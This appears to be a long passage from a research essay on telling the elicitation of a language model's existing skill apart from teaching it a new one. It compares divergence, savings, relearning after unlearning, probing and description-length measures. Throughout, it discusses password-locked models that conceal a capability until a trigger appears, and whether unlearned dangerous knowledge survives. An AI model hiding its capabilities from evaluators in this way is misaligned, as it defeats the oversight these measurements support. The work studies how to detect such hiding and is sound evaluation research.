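A model's behaviour can change greatly without the model learning anything. Unlocking the password-locked model that Greenblatt and colleagues built changes its output on almost every programming problem. Suppose a good program has 200 tokens, and the locked model gives each of them, on average, half the probability that the unlocked model does. The divergence is then 200 × ln 2, or about 139 nats. Teaching a pre-trained model one row of the arbitrary table takes ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and making UNIFORM give a particular ten-token answer every time takes 108 nats. Any limit on divergence high enough to count the unlocking as elicitation would therefore count both of the other changes too.

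Dividing by the number of tokens would reverse the order in this example, since the unlocking comes to 0.7 nats per token. But an elicitor could then use a long reply to hide what the model has been taught. A table entry in the middle of a 200-token paragraph adds only 0.03 nats per token. Averaging over a wide range of prompts also hides the teaching, because a model that has learned the table behaves as before on everything else.

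Accessible support also has trouble with the locked model. Without the password, the model's samples resemble those of the weaker model it imitates, so good programs may not appear within any reasonable number of attempts. The fine-tuning that unlocks them would then count as creating the skill. An evaluator could instead include everything the model does under any prompt, including prompts that contain the password. But a password of ten random letters has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities to try, whereas a single demonstration is often enough to unlock the skill.

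Distance between weights correctly treats the unlocking as a small change, but it also gives a small value when a very wide random network learns a table, because the weights barely move. The KL divergence on the table's questions clearly shows that change. Distance between behaviours is also more reliable for a random network that learns French, since almost every token of its output has to change. Neither distance reliably excludes the arbitrary table in a pre-trained model, because the weights can move very little and the behaviour changes on only a thousand questions.

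In mathematics, measuring distance by weights usually supports classifying the training as elicitation, because reinforcement learning changes the weights so little. If distance is measured by behaviour, the classification depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2 per cent of the competition problems on a single attempt and 69.1 per cent within 256, so an evaluator who allows 256 attempts will conclude that it could already solve most of them, while one who allows a single attempt will attribute much of the later improvement to training.

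## Savings compared with training from scratch

A network can behave almost exactly like one that has never seen Korean and yet learn Korean much faster. Comparing the outputs would not reveal the difference, but comparing the cost of training would. An evaluator could therefore measure how much a model's earlier training reduces the cost of reaching a given score. The standard of comparison is a random network of the same design, trained until it reaches that score:

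saving = 1 − *C*<sub>FT</sub> / *C*<sub>scratch</sub>

Here *C*<sub>FT</sub> is the data or compute that the pre-trained model needs, and *C*<sub>scratch</sub> is what the random network needs. If the pre-trained model needs 1,000 examples and the random network needs ten million, the saving is 99.99 per cent. With a high cutoff, such as 99 per cent, fine-tuning counts as elicitation if the saving exceeds the cutoff and as teaching otherwise.

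The trivialization objection fails against this test. If the model being assessed is a random network, fine-tuning it is training from scratch, so the saving is zero however long the training lasts and however well the network performs afterwards. This zero is an average, because random networks with different starting weights learn at slightly different speeds. The test also avoids the problems that borrowed denominators and wasted compute cause for a limit on the share of pre-training compute.

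### How much data pre-training saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured savings of this kind in units of data. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, some were pretrained on ordinary text, and others were pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated how much Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss.

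Suppose the fine-tuned model used *D<sub>F</sub>* characters of Python and the random network would have needed *D<sub>F</sub>* + *D<sub>T</sub>*. Hernandez and colleagues call *D<sub>T</sub>* the effective data transferred, and the saving is

1 − *D<sub>F</sub>* / (*D<sub>F</sub>* + *D<sub>T</sub>*) = *D<sub>T</sub>* / (*D<sub>F</sub>* + *D<sub>T</sub>*).

When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

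*D<sub>T</sub>* = *k* · *D<sub>F</sub>*<sup>*α*</sup> · *N*<sup>*β*</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. For models pre-trained on text, *k* = 19,000, *α* = 0.18 and *β* = 0.38. Take a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters. Then *D<sub>F</sub>*<sup>0.18</sup> is about 9.7 and *N*<sup>0.38</sup> is about 774, so

*D<sub>T</sub>* ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ characters.

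That is about 475 times the fine-tuning data, a saving of 99.8 per cent. For the same case, Hernandez and colleagues use the measured losses to estimate a multiple of roughly 1,000, a saving of 99.9 per cent. Doubling the estimate of the transferred data therefore raises the saving by only a tenth of a percentage point.

A saving this large need not mean that the model could already write Python. The pre-training text probably contained some Python, so Hernandez and colleagues checked how much this mattered. Before fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 per cent of that text. The researchers then added that much Python to the pre-training data. If stray Python had explained the original result, this equivalent amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. They conclude that most of the benefit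 came from the natural-language text, which means a model can need over 99 per cent less data to learn a programming language largely because it was trained on English.

The saving also depends on the score the evaluator requires. With ten times as much Python, the fine-tuned model reaches a better loss, but the formula's multiple falls from 475 to about 72 and the saving falls to 98.6 per cent. The same pre-trained model would therefore pass a 99 per cent cutoff only if the evaluator used the lower standard.

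Pre-training can even do harm when data is plentiful. On more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better from random weights than after pre-training. Small pre-trained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data a random network needs to reach 99 per cent of its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare pre-training here to a bad set of starting weights. They did not investigate whether better training settings would prevent it, and they allow that large models might behave differently. Where ossification occurs, the fine-tuned model never reaches the score, so *C*<sub>FT</sub> is infinite and the test ranks the pre-trained model below a random one. This ranking fairly describes how the model learns, but it is a strange measure of capability, since the model may already write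 passable code.

Python is only one target, and pre-training helps others to very different degrees. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a formula with a "transfer gap", a term for how poorly pre-training on one kind of data substitutes for another, and finds that the gap varies widely between datasets. Transfer was also uneven in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026), where some kinds of scan gained little from training on the others. At one fixed training budget, the error was 51 per cent lower when the researchers allowed for this in dividing up the budget than when they ignored transfer. A cutoff of 99 per cent would therefore be easy to pass on some tasks and hard on others, largely regardless of whether the model already has the skill.

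### Relearning a skill that someone has removed

Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or skills from a trained model, use a similar measure to check whether the removal worked. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes "relearn time", the number of passes through the removed data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. The Anamnesis Index divides this by the time needed by a model that had ordinary training without that data, and allows a margin around the original accuracy. An index near 1 suggests that nothing useful is left, while an index far below 1 suggests that some of the information survived. One minus the index is a saving, measured against the model trained without the data instead of a random network.

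Fast relearning proves little without this control, as a table in *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows. The researchers retrained a classifier without each of ten image classes in turn, and each time it scored 0 per cent on the missing class. One relearning procedure then raised its accuracy on that class to between 39 and 86 per cent, depending on the class. Someone who saw only the recovery might have concluded that the classifier already had a hidden ability to recognise the class.

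In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) included the control in two experiments. For the language experiment, they pre-trained a 100-million-parameter network on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second network of the same design, called the "oracle", on only the English. They then trained the bilingual network to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence between them was close to zero, which meant the two models behaved almost identically.

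The researchers then retrained both networks on Korean, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Korean in the original pre-training. The bilingual network learned significantly faster. The arithmetic experiment gave the same result. A 300-million-parameter network had learned all four operations alongside English text, while its oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues tried several training settings on every model and compared the best results, so the difference is unlikely to come from a setting that suited only one of them.

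In a further control, a random network that had learned to imitate the oracle in the same way later picked up the missing material about as slowly as the oracle did. Imitation itself therefore did not speed up relearning, and the bilingual network must have kept something useful in its weights. This is good evidence that a model can have a capability that its outputs do not show. However, the networks were small, and Korean made up half of the bilingual network's pre-training, a share that few skills evaluators care about would reach.

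Relearning can also be slower than learning for the first time. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned something with control generators retrained without it. After brief retraining on handwritten digits, all the unlearned models produced the forgotten digit less often than the control did. On photographs of faces, unlearned models recovered a forgotten attribute more readily than the control learned it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model which has lost a skill will always relearn it faster than a model that never had it.

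### General features speed up almost everything

The large saving on Python from pre-training on English is one example of a wider problem. Pre-training gives a network grammar, common words, ways of copying from earlier text and much else that almost any text task requires. A randomly initialized network has to learn all of this before it can start learning the task itself.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pre-trained networks on educational web pages after removing the most medical documents, which held 20 per cent of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each network on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a network of the same size trained on the unfiltered pages. Some of the filtered networks had also been through a standard unlearning method after pre-training. Others had undergone suppression during pre-training, in which occasional training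 steps worsened their predictions of medical text. The table gives the fine-tuning data each network needed, in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Filtered | Filtered, then unlearned | Filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest filtered network needed only about 100,000 tokens to make up for the medical documents it had missed. A random network of that size could hardly learn English grammar from so little text. Measured against a random network, the filtered one therefore saved almost everything, although its pre-training had left out most of the medicine. (Predicting medical papers is partly a matter of style, so this doesn't show that it had caught up on medical knowledge to the same extent.)

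The suppressed network with 1,030 million parameters also saved nearly all the data that a random network needed. But it needed about 20 times as much data as the filtered network, so its saving measured against that network was about −1,900 per cent. The saving from the same training run can therefore be large and positive or large and negative, depending on the baseline.

The arbitrary-table model shows a saving for the same reason. Suppose a pre-trained network needs 10 passes to memorise the 1,000 rows, while a randomly initialised network needs 1,000 passes because it must first learn to tell the names apart and produce numbers. The saving is 99 per cent, even though the pre-trained network had not stored any of the rows before fine-tuning. If an evaluator counted distinct rows instead of passes, the saving would be zero, because no row helps with another and both networks would need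 all 1,000.

This repair works for the table but not for ordinary facts. After one sentence saying that an invented country has moved its capital, a pre-trained model can answer questions about it, but a random network would first need a very large amount of text to understand the questions. Pre-training saves close to 100 per cent of the distinct data, and nearly all of that saving is text the random network would need to learn English.

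### Easy tasks and unsuitable baselines

Easy tasks cause the opposite error. If a base model needs eight examples to learn to answer "yes" to every question, and a random network needs ten, the saving is only 20 per cent. The training then counts as teaching under the test, although the base model could already say "yes" before it.

Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment comes close to this difficulty. In the discussion of their forum post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of them points out that even the oracle, which had never seen multiplication or division, reached 50 per cent after the same retraining. The problems used small whole numbers, and the oracle could already add and subtract. A pass mark of 50 per cent would leave much less room for a saving than one of 80 per cent.

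The random network also needs training data, and the test's rules do not specify which. Suppose it may use only the elicitor's fine-tuning data. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that a randomly initialised model, trained on the same data as a pre-trained one, failed to acquire basic language and scored nearly 0 per cent. The amount of training needed from scratch is then infinite, and the saving is 100 per cent for every pre-trained model that reaches the score, whatever it knew beforehand.

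Suppose instead that the random network may use any text at all. For advanced skills, the cheapest known route from random weights may well be ordinary pre-training followed by the same fine-tuning. The saving is then

1 − *C*<sub>FT</sub> / (*C*<sub>PT</sub> + *C*<sub>FT</sub>).

If fine-tuning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, the saving is 99 per cent. The savings test is then equivalent to a limit on fine-tuning compute as a share of pre-training compute, and it has all the difficulties of that limit except the one about random networks.

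The measured saving also depends on how well the training from scratch is tuned. Hernandez and colleagues used settings that others had chosen for learning English from scratch, and on their smallest datasets training ended before the step size had risen to its full value. If better settings made the network trained from scratch ten times as efficient and left the fine-tuned model unchanged, a saving of 99.9 per cent would drop to 99 per cent. A careful baseline takes many runs. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), which studies models for particle physics, compares training from scratch with four kinds of pre-training at twelve sizes, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 300 runs. Nobody is likely to do that many runs with the largest language models.

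### Comparing with a model that never saw the material

For many of these cases, a model never trained on the particular material is a better baseline than a random network. It also has the general features, so any difference in the training needed must come from that material. The arbitrary table gives a saving of zero on average, because it didn't exist at the time of pre-training and the model is therefore its own control. The random network has a negative saving on Korean, because a network that knows English will almost certainly learn Korean faster. The locked model should have a large positive saving over a similar model that never learned to program. This version of the test therefore classifies all three clear cases correctly, though the exact figure for the locked model is unknown.

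Training a control model without the material takes a lot of compute, however. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied the removal of dangerous biological knowledge by training models on filtered and unfiltered data, each on 550 billion tokens. One control may not be enough either. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that the right reference is the whole range of models that training without the material could produce, because chance affects every training run.

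Filtering is also imperfect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In their experiments, they removed medical material from the pre-training data, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. When they filtered documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When they filtered tokens, it did only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. Both versions might pass as "never trained" on medicine, although the document-filtered one knew considerably more about it.

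School mathematics is even harder to remove. Numbers and simple sums appear in recipes, timetables and news reports, so a model without any of them would lack much more than the ability to solve word problems. If an ordinary base model learned to solve such problems a hundred times faster than this control, it might already have had the skill, or only the basic knowledge the skill builds on, so the comparison would not settle the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis.

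### Subtracting a control task

If retraining a whole model is too expensive, an evaluator could keep the random network as the baseline and measure the saving on both the real task and a control task that the model cannot have learned. Subtracting the control saving from the real one should leave the part due to knowledge of the real task rather than to general features.

Dividing the reduction factors is a better way to compare savings than subtracting percentages, which hides most of the difference. If pre-training reduces the training needed for the real task by a factor of 10,000 and for the control by a factor of 1,000, the savings are 99.99 and 99.9 per cent, which differ by only 0.09 percentage points. Dividing the factors shows that pre-training helped ten times as much with the real task.

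The answer still depends on the control. To test multiplication, an evaluator might invent an operation in which *a* ∗ *b* means 3*a* + 2*b* − 7, and write word problems about it in the same style. These would control for reading the question and laying out the answer. But the invented operation uses multiplication by small numbers, so a model that multiplies well will learn it quickly, and subtracting the control result will remove part of the skill being tested. A random table avoids this but controls for much less of what a word problem requires. To isolate the skill, an evaluator needs a control that shares everything with the real task except the skill, which means deciding beforehand what the skill consists of. This may be manageable for multiplication, but people disagree about what skill is involved in solving competition problems or planning an experiment.

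### Whether any percentage marks possession

None of these results gives an obvious cutoff. In the formula for Python, the saving changes smoothly with model size and the amount of data. Lee and colleagues also mixed different amounts of random noise into the weights of unlearned networks, then trained them to recover the skills they were meant to keep. Networks with more noise relearned the forgotten material more slowly. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute spent on recovery, from the level of the unlearned network towards that of the never-trained one. A network halfway between those levels has kept some of its advantage, but the measurements don't show when it stopped having the skill.

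People also lose skills gradually. Ben learned to solve quadratic equations at school and now needs a two-week course to do it again. He would still learn the method much faster than an adult who had never studied it. But an employer who knew that Ben needed 90 per cent less training than such an adult would not know whether he could solve an equation today.

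## Counting the information the elicitor supplies

A refresher course restores some of the mathematics that Ben has lost, and fine-tuning on the arbitrary table gives a model 1,000 numbers that it never had. In both cases someone has to supply the missing information, which information theory can measure in bits. The table takes about 10,000 bits, or 10 per number, while telling a model to answer a worksheet instead of continuing it might take one or two. Under a cutoff in bits, fine-tuning counts as elicitation if the elicitor supplies less information than the cutoff, and as teaching if the elicitor supplies more.

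### When a probe learns the task itself

Researchers who study the internal states of networks have faced an objection much like the trivialization objection. To test whether a network represents grammar, they freeze it and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal vectors. The probe takes the vector for a word and predicts, for example, the word's part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vectors preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A high score may then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents.

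Their remedy is a control task that assigns each word a random tag from the 45 used in the real task. The word keeps that tag wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified 97.2 per cent of the real tags and a probe with a hidden layer identified 97.3 per cent, so they seemed equally good. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the hidden-layer probe scored 92.8 per cent. The hidden-layer probe could memorise nearly the whole vocabulary, so its score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6 per cent and barely changed its score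 on the real tags.

Random tags are not a perfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" always has the same tag in the control task, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. It was the worst of the probes compared by the selectivity measure, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the best. The network's vectors may have raised the probe's score on the control by making the words easy to tell apart.

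*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both the score a probe reaches and the effort it takes to reach it. Suppose Alice has a set of sentences with their tags, Bob has only the sentences, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag probability *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits for that tag. Alice sends a small first block of tags without using a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode and decode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. If the probe learns the task from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits.

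For one layer of ELMo, the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random tags 515, compared with about 5,100 for either set without a probe. The accuracies were much closer, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the real tags still took fewer kilobits (173 against 302). Voita and Titov found that these totals stayed stable when they changed the size of the probe, whereas accuracy did not.

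### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues apply the same idea to fine-tuning. Alice and Bob now start with identical copies of a language model. For each training example, Alice uses the current model to encode the correct response, and both then train their copies on the example. The total number of bits she sends is the sum of the model's losses on the examples, each measured just before the model trains on that example.

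Some of this total is unpredictability that training can't remove, such as a choice between equally good wordings. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the finished model would still need for the same number of new examples. The result is the excess description length:

EDL = Σ ℓ(*θ*<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) − *n* · *L*<sub>test</sub>(*θ*\*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example *i* under the weights *θ*<sub>*i*−1</sub> that the model has just before training on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*<sub>test</sub>(*θ*\*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

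Suppose Alice needs 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to send four examples, 5 bits in total, and the finished model has a test loss of 0.5 bits per example. Encoding four new examples with the finished model would take 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, so the EDL is 5 − 2 = 3 bits. The first example contributes 2.5 of these bits, the second contributes 0.5, and the last two contribute none.

Repeating the examples adds nothing to the 5 bits, because Bob already has the responses and can continue training without Alice. But repetition can help the model learn more from the examples. If further passes reduced the test loss to 0.25 bits, the EDL would rise to 4. The EDL can never exceed the number of bits Alice sent, but it can be negative if the model trains for so long that it gets worse on new examples.

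The result also depends on the training method. If the step size is too small, the model learns slowly, and Alice needs more bits for the later examples than she would with a better step size. Comparisons between models are therefore meaningful only if the evaluator keeps the method the same. Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning for later work.

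### Random labels, choices between rules, and formats

If each of 1,000 training questions has one of eight labels chosen at random, a model that starts with even guesses needs 3 bits per label, or 3,000 in total. The test labels are random too, so however well the model memorises the training labels, it still needs 3 bits for each new one, and the EDL is 3,000 − 3,000 = 0. Donoway and colleagues recommend random labels as a check on real measurements, because a clearly positive result means the data contain something a model can generalise.

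The information that training supplies need not be a skill. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes training adapters on random token sequences, with 704 bits in each sequence. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, because its predictions were suited to ordinary text. Training on the largest dataset reduced this to about 840 bits, even for sequences that were not in the dataset. The adapter had learned what random sequences look like in general, although no sequence helps to predict another.

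A single example can be very informative when a model has to choose between skills it already has. Suppose a model can translate English into eight languages and considers them equally likely. One example in French supplies the 3 bits needed to identify the language, not counting the information in its choice of words, and the model can then translate everything that follows into French. Those 3 bits select French but contain none of its vocabulary.

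Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. They cap an example's contribution at the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. The cap is correct on average, but a surprising answer can contribute more. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. When the answer is "yes", that single word contributes 3 bits and identifies the rule.

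The format of the answers can distort the measurement. A model that has to begin each reply with "The answer is" learns the phrase after a few examples, so the early EDL reflects the phrase more than the skill. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format separately first. Either method works for a fixed phrase, but they help less in mathematics, where people disagree about whether writing out the steps is part of the format or part of the skill.

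Skills made up of many separate facts behave differently. Suppose there are *K* facts, each of which saves Δ bits on its own questions once the model has seen it, and the training examples cover them at random. After *n* examples,

EDL ≈ *K*Δ[1 − (1 + *n*/*K*)*e*<sup>−*n*/*K*</sup>]

At first the EDL grows with the square of *n*, because the model has learned so few facts that most test questions are still as hard as before. The EDL per example peaks at about *n* = 1.79*K*, then falls as more of the examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

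Donoway and colleagues therefore propose using the shape of the curve to distinguish elicitation from teaching. In elicitation, the EDL per example falls from the start as the dataset grows, while in teaching it rises at first. An advantage over the other cutoffs is that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a number. But the derivation uses a highly simplified model of learning, and a run that both elicits and teaches could produce a curve of almost any shape.

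### Measurements on language models

Donoway and colleagues preview some results from a companion paper's experiments on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and one model trained on TinyStories. The two shapes appeared as predicted in arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and random labels gave an EDL near zero. In one experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication using one notation. The model then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task, and its curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape.

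They also found that adapters could hold about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, and more than 1 bit in teaching, before doing noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. *Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Its experiments covered reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following as well as arithmetic and multi-step reasoning.

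The multiplication experiment is the most persuasive of these results because the researchers controlled what the model had learned beforehand. It shows that prior training can greatly reduce the information a model needs. It is less useful for the disputed cases, where a model may have learned all the steps of a skill but not how to combine them.

Averaging over the test questions can also hide what a model learned from fine-tuning. If training lowers the loss by 5 bits on 1 per cent of the questions and leaves the rest unchanged, the average improvement is 0.05 bits. An evaluator looking for a dangerous skill in a narrow area of chemistry would therefore have to test that area separately.

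### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count bits in a way that covers prompts and adapters as well as training data. They define the complexity of a task *T* at score *δ* as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

*C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*) = min{length(*P*) : *P* scores at least *δ* on *T*}

*C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>* | *θ*) is the length of the shortest such program if it may also use a model's weights *θ*. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

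*I*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*; *θ*) = *C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*) − *C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>* | *θ*)

If the shortest program that performs a task is a billion bits long without the model and 2,000 bits long with it, the model contains almost all the information the task requires.

To estimate *C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>* | *θ*), they wrote short Python programs that adapt a model and then run it on the test. Some contain a prompt, others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others contain the weights of an adapter. A program's length includes all this material but not standard software libraries. The programs store prompts and examples compressed with the model itself, so text that the model already predicts well takes up very little space.

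Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 per cent. A script that only runs the model takes 2,952 bits, so the adaptation added about 1,400 bits, or 176 bytes. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

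Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to random weights. Their best GSM8K score with Olmo3-7B was 1.1 per cent from random weights and 67.6 per cent from pre-trained ones. On an instruction-following test, the scores were 26.6 and 68.5 per cent. The random network's 26.6 per cent overstates its ability, because the test checks rules such as "do not use commas", which a model can sometimes satisfy by accident.

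Post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, greatly shortened the programs needed. With the pre-trained Olmo3-7B, reaching the best mathematics score required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. This may be partly because the post-training data included the training questions for both tests, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested the models on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

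All these lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Some are clearly far too high. The smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best pre-trained score on GSM8K only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, long enough to contain a full set of fine-tuned weights. But the compressed training data took only about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the same fine-tuning should reach about the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

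Better coding can make a similar difference for adapters. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) reports that an ordinary rank-4 adapter takes about 1.97 million bits. More compact designs took between 1,691 and 4,501 bits, and the design with the shortest codes made only modestly more errors.

The low score from random weights needs similar caution. The 1.1 per cent is the best that fine-tuning on the task's own data achieved, not a limit on what any program could do. A program of about 112 billion bits could contain all of Olmo3-7B's pre-trained weights and the adaptation that took them to 67.6 per cent, ignore the random weights, and reach the same score.

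Nobody has measured *C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*) for these tasks, because that would require finding the shortest program that works without a pre-trained model. The information *I*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*; *θ*) is therefore also unknown, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer no principled threshold for how many bits would be too many.

Their theory does, however, imply a limit that applies to random networks. Let *K*(*θ*) be the length of the shortest program that prints the weights. Anyone with a program that uses the weights can make it self-contained by adding one that prints them, so

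*C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*) ≤ *C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>* | *θ*) + *K*(*θ*) + constant,

and therefore *I*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*; *θ*) ≤ *K*(*θ*) + constant. A few lines of code and a starting number for the random number generator are enough to reproduce every weight of a typical untrained network, even if it has billions of them. Such a network therefore contains very little information about translation, programming or anything else. This answers the trivialization objection for any task that requires a lot of information, whatever the size of the network.

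### Learning Go from the rules

Training can do more than put information into a network. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Its developers gave it the rules, a network with random weights and a training procedure. Given a board position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. AlphaZero played against itself, choosing moves with a search procedure that used the network's output to look several moves ahead. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

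The rules of Go and AlphaZero's search and training procedure would fit into a fairly short program. That program turns a random network into an expert player, although it needs an enormous amount of computation. Under a cutoff based only on program length, AlphaZero's training would therefore count as elicitation, and the random network would count as having the ability to play Go.

The limit on *I*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*; *θ*) also applies to the trained network. A training program with a fixed random seed reproduces the trained weights exactly, so *K*(*θ*) is small for that network too. By this definition, the expert network contains hardly any more information about Go than the random one. In one sense this is correct, because good play follows from the rules. But a person who has just learned the rules can't play like a champion, and training adds the skill that person lacks.

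Arithmetic has the same problem on a smaller scale. One line of Python can add two numbers, so *C*(*T<sub>δ</sub>*) is tiny, and no network can contain much information about addition, even if it adds perfectly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this by applying their hypothesis only to complex tasks and choosing tests that plausibly require long programs. Their measure is therefore reasonable for translation, which depends on a large and arbitrary vocabulary, but not for skills where a short program can compute the answers.

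Excess description length has a related gap because it does not depend on how much computation the training uses, which Donoway and colleagues consider an advantage. If Alice wanted to give Bob a trained AlphaZero, she would not have to send him any games, because he could run the self-play himself. Reinforcement learning on language models can also supply little information while using a great deal of computation, especially if a program checks the answers. An elicitor could provide a few thousand programming problems with automatic tests and train the model on them for months.

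### Charging for time as well as length

A possible reply is to count computation as part of the cost. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Applied to a task and a model, it becomes

min{length(*P*) + log₂ time(*P*) : *P* scores at least *δ* on *T*, given *θ*}.

The logarithm comes from counting the steps needed to search for a program. There are 2<sup>ℓ</sup> programs of ℓ bits. If the right one takes *t* steps to run, running them all for *t* steps each takes about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> · *t* steps, and the logarithm of this is ℓ + log₂ *t*. One more bit of length therefore lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time.

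Levin's measure does distinguish the trained Go network from the random one. Suppose training takes 10²³ operations and choosing a move with the trained network takes 10¹³. The time term is about 76 bits for a program that starts from random weights and about 43 bits for one that starts from the trained weights. Starting from the trained network therefore lowers the total by 33 bits, plus the length of the training code.

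That is very few bits for ten billion times as much computation. Four rows of the arbitrary table add about 40 bits, so the measure counts four random numbers as a bigger contribution than all of AlphaZero's training. This weighting makes sense for someone searching through every possible program, but it doesn't match the resources an evaluator or an attacker needs for training.

The evaluator could instead set separate limits on length and computation, which works better than either limit alone. A compute limit of 10²⁰ operations would exclude AlphaZero's training in the example. That limit alone would still let a small random network train on over 160 billion tokens of text, but a length limit of a few thousand bits would prevent this, because no program that short could supply that much text.

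Skills that take little compute and little information to teach would still count as elicited. One of the mostly random transformers described earlier learned to add ten-digit numbers from ten million examples. Its training took about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, assuming 33 tokens per example, and a short program can generate all the sums. Unlocking MMLU in a 7-billion-parameter locked model was estimated earlier to take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Under a compute limit that allows this unlocking, the random transformer would therefore also count as having been capable of addition before training.

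### Selecting a skill and supplying one

Counting bits works very well for the locked model. A password of ten random letters contains about 47 bits, so a program that adds it to the prompt is only slightly longer than one that just runs the model. The count depends only on the length of the final program, so it stays low even if the password is almost impossible to guess. This improves on accessible support, which depends on what an evaluator can find by sampling.

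An elicitor without the password must supply more bits. One demonstration of the 200-token program from the earlier example gives Greenblatt and colleagues' locked model about 200 bits of EDL. Unlocking MMLU performance with 300 four-option questions takes up to 600 bits if the model starts by guessing evenly among the options.

The EDL of the arbitrary table depends on the test. If the test uses new names, the EDL is close to zero once the model knows the format, even though training has taught it 1,000 numbers. If it covers the names in the table, the EDL is about 10,000 bits, which is the more useful result. But a cutoff of 600 bits, high enough to count the unlocking of MMLU as elicitation, would also count learning a 60-row table as elicitation.

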